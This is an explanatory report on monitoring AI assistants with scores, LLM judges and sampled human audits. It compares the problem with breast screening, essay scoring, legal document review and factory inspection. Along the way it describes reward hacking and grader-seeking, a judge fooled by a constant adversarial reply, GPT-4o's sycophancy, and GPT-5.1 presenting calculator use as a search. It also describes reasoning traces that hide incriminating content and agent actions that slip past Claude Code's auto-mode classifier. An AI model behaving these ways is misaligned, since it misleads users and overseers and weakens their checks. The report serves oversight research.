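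Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022. They worked with reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. One large reward model played the part of human judgement, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The researchers then selected answers using a small model's score and checked the large model's rating. When they picked the best of n answers, the true gain followed this curve:

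gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the system's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, picking the best of 10 answers raises the "true" rating by 0.83, the best of 150 raises it by 1.00, and the best of 10,000 raises it by only 0.81, although the small model's score keeps rising. Training on the score produced a similar rise and fall. The decline was less severe with larger imitators. The "true" rating also came from a model, so the curve might look different with human ratings.

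LLM judges can fail badly when someone deliberately tries to fool them. Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported at a 2025 conference that a program giving the same irrelevant reply to every question reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark graded by an LLM. Because they designed the reply to exploit the judge, the figure is weak evidence about the judge's errors on ordinary answers.

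OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had rewarded a playful style for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs on the same problems. The reward applied only when the personality was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the models' outputs went into later training data, which could reinforce the pattern.

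The goblins were mostly harmless, and OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but the same process could spread a more harmful habit. If the retailer rewarded its assistant for satisfying customers, and customers liked hearing that a supervisor would call, the assistant might promise such calls more and more often.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

A system trained on a score may also learn to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint OpenAI and Apollo Research project, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing what models had learned about their graders.

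They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For the first copy, the documents said that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in code) and that the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the second copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share of comprehensions in the second copy

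If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap near zero. The conflict between the grader's and developer's preferences matters because a model told only about the grader's might assume that the developer's are the same.

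The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In two honesty tests, whether the documents said that graders reward honesty affected the late version's behaviour much more than the early version's.

To check the method, the team measured a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the behavior less strongly.

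The o3 results give a reason to doubt a good compliance score, because two models can earn the same score in a test and only one may behave well where no grader is present. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for this tendency during training. The results do not show how released models behave, since those also go through safety training.

A retailer that buys its model cannot do that, but it can make its tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations and has a new model write the last reply. Asked whether conversations came from a test or from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

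The retailer also needs a measure that nobody optimises. It could audit a random sample of outputs each month and never use the labels to train the assistant or choose between versions. If the score improves for months while the audited violation rate stays the same, the assistant has probably become better at earning the score. Once the retailer starts choosing versions by their audit results, it is optimising the audit too and would need new labels for any later check.

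### A new judge, or a new model behind the same judge

The score can change because the judge changed. In the triage example, the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it flagged 5,850 answers a month. Suppose the retailer replaces it with a judge whose sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 98%. With the same 1,000 violations, the new judge flags 2,780 answers. Missed violations double from 100 to 200, but the change looks like progress because the flagged share falls by more than half.

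Switching to a better judge also makes new scores hard to compare with those from earlier months. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compared three OpenAI models as judges of conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 was better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at finding real faults without raising false alarms. The more capable judges' severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 7, were also closer to the experts'. If the retailer made such an upgrade, the new judge would catch faults that the old one had missed, and the assistant would seem to have got worse even if it hadn't changed.

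The retailer should therefore record the judge's version with every score and have the old and new judges grade the same answers before it switches. Solozobov describes a similar arrangement at the payments company Adyen, which runs "ghost" models alongside its live ones to detect divergence. If those answers include 200 known violations, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% means about 20 more misses, which is easy to see. The retailer can regrade the same answers every week in case the supplier changes the judge without notice.

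A monitor can also become less informative when the system it watches changes. Some monitors read a model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the new model's traces are less likely to contain incriminating information than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this shows the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading traces.

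In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The flag count alone can't establish whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. Astra also did better at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's other evaluations, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

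Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer understand a model's reasoning at all.

The retailer should remeasure the judge's sensitivity whenever the model behind the assistant changes. It can also rely more on records of what the assistant did. For example, a payment log shows whether an identity check came before a refund, however the model worded its reasoning.

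### A baseline that moves with the decline

Many monitors compare each month with the one before, so that seasonal changes and new products do not trigger alarms forever. These monitors can miss a slow decline in quality. Suppose the assistant's violation rate grows by a tenth each month, from 1% to 1.1% and then 1.21%, and the alarm goes off when the rate is at least 25% higher than in the previous month. The alarm never goes off, although the rate passes 3% after a year and almost reaches 10% after two. Comparing each month with the average of the previous three does not help, because the rate is only about 21% above that average.

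A comparison with the first month would trigger the alarm after three months. An absolute limit of 2% would do so after eight.

Solozobov lists gradual drift within tolerance bands as the blind spot of monitors that track rejection rates or manual review volume. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins also spread gradually. When OpenAI first investigated in November 2025, ChatGPT was mentioning goblins nearly three times as often as before GPT-5.1, but the overall level did not look alarming. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, in which the habit was even stronger.

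A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. In Solozobov's loan data, natural change over the years pushed the severity score to its maximum. The retailer can run both comparisons, using last month to detect sudden failures and a fixed period to detect slow ones. When the fixed period is too old to be useful, the retailer should replace it only with a period whose violation rate has been measured by a human audit. Otherwise, the accumulated decline becomes part of the new baseline.

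The reviewers' standards may drift as well. Mixing some answers from the original validation into each audit, without telling the reviewers, would show whether they still label those answers the same way.

### Blind spots that the judge shares with the system

If the judge and the assistant come from similar models, they may have learned the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

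Models from the same company shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the judge from another supplier may help less than the retailer expects. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that LLM judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

Correlation reduces the value of a second judge. If each of two judges misses a share m of violations, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

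m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each judge missed 10% of violations (m = 10%) and their misses were independent, both would miss the same 1% of violations, or 10 of the retailer's 1,000 each month. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss the same 5.5%, or 55. The retailer can estimate the correlation by running both judges on violations that people have found.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the assistant do not invalidate a sensitivity figure based on careful human labels of the assistant's own answers, because the judge's misses in that sample already include them. The figure can be wrong if another model produced the known violations or people planted them, or if the retailer later moves the assistant to a model more like the judge.

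*SpecEval* partly checks whether developers' own judges are too lenient. Ahmed and colleagues compared the scores that developers' models gave themselves with an average over judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the two were not very different. This is some evidence against strong favouritism, but it cannot rule out a mistake shared by all three judges, such as the one they arguably made on the CPR instructions.

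The way the test was built adds to the problem. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, answered them and graded the answers, and those grades helped decide which prompts were used. If GPT-4.1 could not detect a certain kind of violation, it would have graded answers containing it as compliant, and nothing in this process would have marked those prompts as difficult.

A different kind of check is more valuable than another similar judge. Code that reads the payment log does not share an LLM's misunderstandings, and people probably share fewer of them.

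### Averages that hide a failing group

An update may improve most answers and ruin a few. Suppose 2,000 of the retailer's monthly answers go to customers who write in Portuguese, and an update affects those answers differently from the rest.

| | Answers | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98,000 | 980 (1%) | 784 (0.8%) |
| Portuguese | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 200 (10%) |
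| **All** | **100,000** | **1,000 (1%)** | **984 (0.98%)** |

The overall violation rate falls slightly while the rate for Portuguese speakers rises tenfold. A random audit of 1,000 answers would include about 20 in Portuguese, two of them violations, and the retailer would have no reason to notice.

If reviewers read 100 answers from each language and raised an alarm at four or more violations, the retailer would detect the new rate in Portuguese 99% of the time. With 30 groups, however, reviewers would need 100 hours a month, and even if every group had a violation rate of 1%, about 43% of months would have at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to five violations would lower that share to about 10% of months and still detect a 10% violation rate 98% of the time.

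The retailer also has to group its answers in the right way. OpenAI's investigators found the source of the goblins after noticing that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The investigators might have found nothing if they had grouped the responses by language or country.

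An average over single answers can also miss a failure that appears only over a whole conversation. Sheahan describes an assistant that ended almost every message with the same optional offer, eight times in a row, instead of taking the obvious next step. Each message was harmless on its own, but the user became annoyed. The retailer should have people or a judge read some whole conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

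OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update describes several of these failures occurring together. The update included changes that had each looked beneficial individually, among them a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses.

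The user test before launch also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching this fault. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The offline evaluations came from a different source but did not specifically track sycophancy.

The expert testers were not told to look for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But their vague unease was the only correct warning. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and user tests overrule the testers. That is fair in hindsight, though OpenAI's account leaves out how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Stopping a launch over any doubt could cause many needless delays.

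OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, it could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since added sycophancy to its deployment evaluations and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good.

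### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users received worse responses from Claude that August and September. The models had not changed. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted wrong characters, such as Thai script in an English answer, and a third sometimes dropped the most probable next word.

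The routing bug began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

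The average also hid how unevenly the problem affected users, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users make 100 requests each and 0.8% of requests go wrong. If the errors are random, about 550 users see at least one, usually only one or two. If each user always gets the same server, eight users get only degraded responses and the other 992 see no problem. The average is the same in both cases, but the second produces the contradictory reports that confused Anthropic's engineers.

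Benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not reveal the decline. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a final result can look fine after a faulty step. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed. Users noticed first, in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation until late that month. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on its production systems, where they might catch a routing error.

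Users complained again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What internal checks had found |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, with much shorter waits |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing, in human and automated code reviews, tests and internal use |
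| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | No decline, after several weeks of testing |

In the first case, the evaluations had found the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. A more accurate score would not have prevented that mistake.

The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so tests on fresh sessions would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external versions. After users complained that Claude was forgetful and repetitive, engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

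The short-answer instruction passed every evaluation in the original set. During the investigation, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction. A drop this small is hard to detect. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks, a team would need about 2,900 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of finding it.

Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release risky changes gradually. The company says users' reports helped it find the faults in both years.

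### When software caught what people missed

Automated checks sometimes find faults that people overlook. While investigating the deletion bug, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced it. The reviewer found the bug, which several human reviewers had missed, when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but it did not find the bug with the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic already knew these changes contained a bug, so the test shows the tool could have caught it but doesn't measure how many false alarms it would raise in daily use.

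Sheahan provides evidence from real conversations. LLM judges looked for exchanges in which users' mood had worsened, then examined whether ChatGPT had contributed. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's Model Spec. Users seemed to have missed some of the faults the judges reported, but users are not trained reviewers and may lack the information to recognise a false answer.

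GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This "calculator hacking" was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and its replay method might have caught it before release. OpenAI says that automated auditing of replayed conversations would have revealed the behaviour, though this finding was also made in hindsight. The company tested the method more strictly on GPT-5.4 by registering predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before release. Across all the releases it studied, most of them in hindsight, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger.

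Before it replaces the assistant's model, the retailer could use this method by having the new model answer last month's messages and comparing the judge's flags. If the predicted violation rate were 1%, an error of up to a factor of 1.5 would mean an actual rate between 0.67% and 1.5%. OpenAI also found the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At the retailer, a failure that rare would still affect about six customers a year.

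## Cases in which a score was allowed to reduce human checking

Hospitals, testing companies, lawyers, factories and software developers have used scores or inspection records to reduce human checking. Some still had a person check every case, some had people check only a random sample, and one group did neither for most decisions. They also differ in how much evidence they had before reducing the checks and in what causes them to bring the checks back.

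### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI risk score could decide which mammograms needed two readers. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

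Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. An interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033. The Engineer's *AI supported mammography identifies cancer and cuts workload for radiologists* reports 46,345 readings for 40,003 women in the AI group and 83,231 readings for 40,030 women in the double-reading group, a reduction of 44%. At 50 readings an hour, the reduction saved about 740 hours. Every woman still had at least one reader, so at least 84% of the AI group must have had exactly one.

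Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reports that radiologists in the AI group also detected cancer in more women, 338 compared with 262 in the control group. The AI group does not seem to have had more false alarms, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups at the interim analysis.

A count of detected cancers does not show how many the radiologists missed, so the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening failed to detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported this result in January 2026, three years after the last women joined the trial. The table combines its figures with the counts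 above.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This non-inferiority trial set its margin at a 20% rise in interval cancers. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The system narrowly passed, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

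The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without preventing harm. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is reassuring on this point, although the researchers present this comparison as descriptive.

The trial compared two whole systems, so it does not show that dropping the second reader was harmless in itself. The software's marks may have helped radiologists find more extra cancers than they missed for lack of a second reader. A hospital that adopted single reading without the marks could not rely on the trial's result.

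A hospital also could not safely keep the same cut-off after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a screening model on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. Under the rule in MASAI, which used version 1.7 of a system called Transpara, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had a single reader.

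In MASAI, a mammogram that scores 10 gets a second reader, but this restores double reading only for that woman. A decision to restore it for everyone would depend on continuing to count interval cancers, which take years to accumulate.

### Essay scoring with one human rater

The testing company ETS has a similar arrangement for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. A trained person scores each essay, and then a program called e-rater scores it. If the two scores are close, the final score is their average. If not, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

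Williamson, Xi and Breyer set out ETS's criteria for using such a program in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012):

- The program's agreement with human raters must be at least 0.70, both as a correlation and as a quadratic weighted kappa. This kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.
- That agreement may be at most 0.10 lower than the agreement between two people.
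- The average machine and human scores may differ by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.10 within any subgroup of test takers.

A correlation of 0.70 is a modest requirement, since it means that the program's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores. The second criterion is stricter when human raters agree well with each other. If two human raters have a kappa of 0.85, a program with a kappa of 0.72 meets the first criterion but fails the second.

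The subgroup limit addresses differences between groups that an overall average can hide, as it did for the retailer's Portuguese-speaking customers. In 2012 the ETS researchers Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali reported one such difference: e-rater gave essays by test takers from mainland China higher scores, on average, than human raters did.

A second person scores an essay only when the first rater and the program disagree, so a mistake they share goes uncorrected. The first rater is still a strong safeguard against fluent nonsense. Les Perelman, a former writing director at MIT, built a generator of meaningless essays that earned high marks from automated scorers. A person would give such an essay a low score, and the disagreement would send it to a second rater.

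Texas has reduced human checking further. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that software would score most written answers in the state's school tests, and that people would score about a quarter, including those on which the software had low confidence. Most answers would therefore have no human score to compare with the software's.

### Legal review and the sample of the unread pile

In American lawsuits, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching millions of emails. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label some documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers stop reading below a cut-off. Lawyers call these unread documents the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample.

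The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) explains why a court might insist on such a test. The parties in the case, which concerned drug prices, had agreed to search by keyword. The defendants objected that sampling the null set would be expensive but offered no evidence of the cost. The judge found the sample reasonable and noted that it was already part of technology-assisted review (TAR). He also observed that litigants sometimes prefer not to know what they have missed. A manager who has promised savings from a drift score may also prefer not to know what the score has missed.

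The plaintiffs had asked for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) puts the number at 2,399 and says the profession has an "odd fixation" on it. The margin is two points in the worst case, when half of the pile is relevant. If the elusion rate is about 3%, it is about 0.7 points.

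Lawyers also estimate recall (their word for sensitivity), which is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. In a lawsuit over chicken prices, *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) required an expert to read a sample of 3,000 documents from three piles without knowing which pile each came from. The table applies this method to an invented collection of a million documents.

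| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judged relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 475 | 95,000 |
| Reviewers judged irrelevant | 100,000 | 500 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Software excluded, nobody read | 800,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 20,000 |

Estimated recall is 95,000/117,000, or 81%. Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but is not enough to establish one, because the importance of the missed documents also counts. If the sample shows that a substantial number of significant documents remain among those rejected, the review continues and the parties repeat the validation as needed.

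Elusion in this example is only 50/2,000, or 2.5%, but a low elusion rate can accompany poor recall. If the reviewers had found only 20,000 relevant documents and everything else stayed the same, elusion would still be 2.5%, but recall would fall to 48%.

This matters for newer agreements that set a limit on elusion. One such agreement is in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case that authors brought against a maker of AI chips and models. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the July 2026 court order containing the parties' agreed rules for review by generative AI. The rules call for a sample of the excluded documents, again with 95% confidence and a two-point margin, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, by the lawyer Twigger, explains that the parties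 must confer and take corrective measures if the rate is higher. The party using AI must also report recall, which the elusion limit does not measure, and people must confirm every decision to withhold a document as legally privileged.

The retailer could not use the same 3% limit. Only 1% of its answers are violations, so a score that passed every answer would meet the limit.

Repeating the test also weakens it. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes teams that draw a sample, resume the review if the sample fails, and test again until one passes. This makes them more likely to stop on a lucky sample. If an inadequate review had a 5% chance of passing each time and the extra reading did not improve it, it would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

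In older TAR, a lawyer still judged the documents that the software ranked highly. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn used generative AI to make the final relevance decisions, and people checked samples from each category. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned whether this was permissible. The plaintiffs did ask for the elusion estimates. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that the judge refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production.

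That is hard for the plaintiffs, since a sample of the excluded documents is the most direct evidence of a deficiency. But Berman and colleagues report that in a July 2026 case between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber, a court in the same district ordered the company to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant.

### Smaller samples after a run of good batches

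ISO 2859-1, an international standard for factory inspection, contains explicit rules for reducing inspection and for returning to normal inspection. Inspectors take a random sample from each batch (lot) and accept or reject the whole lot based on that sample. For a lot of 2,000 items and a quality limit of 1% defective, a normal sample is 125 items, and the lot passes with up to three defects. Under reduced inspection, the sample is 50 items.

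A supplier earns reduced inspection through a "switching score", which starts at zero. In the 1999 edition of the standard, each lot in this example adds three points if it would also have passed under the next stricter limit, which allows two defects; otherwise the score returns to zero. At 30 points, which takes ten such lots in a row, inspectors may switch to the smaller sample if production is steady and the responsible authority approves.

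The requirement to pass ten lots in a row is demanding. A factory where 0.5% of items are defective has a 77% chance of passing any given ten. The chance falls to 25% if 1% of items are defective, and to about 0.2% if 2% are.

Reduced inspection ends if a single lot is rejected or production becomes irregular. Under normal inspection, two rejections within five consecutive lots lead to tightened inspection, which applies stricter criteria until five lots in a row pass. If five lots are rejected under tightened inspection, inspectors stop accepting lots under the scheme until the supplier has improved its process.

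Unlike a drift score, the switching score summarises what inspectors found in random samples, so nobody has to show that it tracks defects. The retailer could apply the same logic to its audits, for example by cutting its monthly sample from 1,000 answers to 400 after ten good months and returning to 1,000 after one bad month. A new model, judge or policy would also end the reduction, because production would no longer be steady.

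### Automated approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before it ran most commands or changed files. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an alternative that Anthropic launched as a research preview in March 2026. Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, which users can inspect and undo later. An LLM classifier judges the rest, such as commands that delete data or send it elsewhere. Its fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions.

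Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the error rates of the first stage alone and of both stages together.

| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
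| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes. It is also the least certain figure, since it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

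Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that compared auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

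The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a clear case of approval by habit. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own data was at risk. Each session also contained only one dangerous command, of a kind the researchers considered obvious. The study is good evidence that auto mode works better than inattentive approval, but it does not compare auto mode with careful review.

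Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

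Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This rule catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it counts only the actions the classifier blocks. If the classifier began to miss a larger share of dangerous actions, it would block fewer of them, and manual approval would return less often. Reviewing a random sample of allowed actions would remedy this. The retailer's flagged answers have the same limitation.

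### How much human checking survived

| Case | What the score or record reduced | Human checking that remained | What restores fuller checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Second reader for scores of 1 to 9 | One reader for every woman | A score of 10 |
| GRE essays | Second rater | One rater for every essay | Disagreement between rater and program |
| Legal review | Reading below the cut-off | Random sample of the unread pile, if the parties agree or a court orders it | Too many relevant documents in the sample |
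| ISO 2859-1 | Part of each sample | A smaller random sample from each lot | One rejected lot, or irregular production |
| Claude Code auto mode | Most approval requests | Whatever the user chooses to review | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session |

Auto mode comes closest to removing human checking, since most actions go ahead without a person and the rules do not require anyone to sample them later. Its justification also differs from MASAI's, because MASAI had to match a system of two trained readers, while auto mode replaced human approvals that caught about one planted danger in seven.

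MASAI and ETS could remove one human reader and still have another. The retailer would start with at most one reader per answer, so copying their design would mean having people read all 100,000 answers. Legal review and factory inspection are closer models if the retailer wants to leave most answers unread.

### Where the analogy with AI answers breaks down

When lawyers have an expert read a random sample of the null set, the result continues to apply because no new documents enter the set. The retailer's audit covers only last month's answers, and next month's may differ. Factories face the same uncertainty, so the ISO rules allow reduced inspection only while production is steady. An LLM does not meet that condition if its supplier can update it without notice.

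Radiologists eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed, whatever score the software gave, because the patients develop symptoms and see a doctor. The retailer has no comparable way to learn about violations it missed, since customers' complaints reveal only some of them.

The things being checked in these cases are also simpler. An inspector can list the defects that matter in a bolt, and MASAI screened each mammogram mainly for breast cancer. The assistant's promises of a call from a supervisor showed that no such list covers everything it might do wrong.

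Finally, unlike a mammogram, an assistant's output can change in response to the score if the retailer trains the assistant on the judge's grades or has it rewrite answers until they pass. Essay scoring is the closest parallel here, because students learn what earns marks and their answers are open-ended text. ETS still has a person read every GRE essay.
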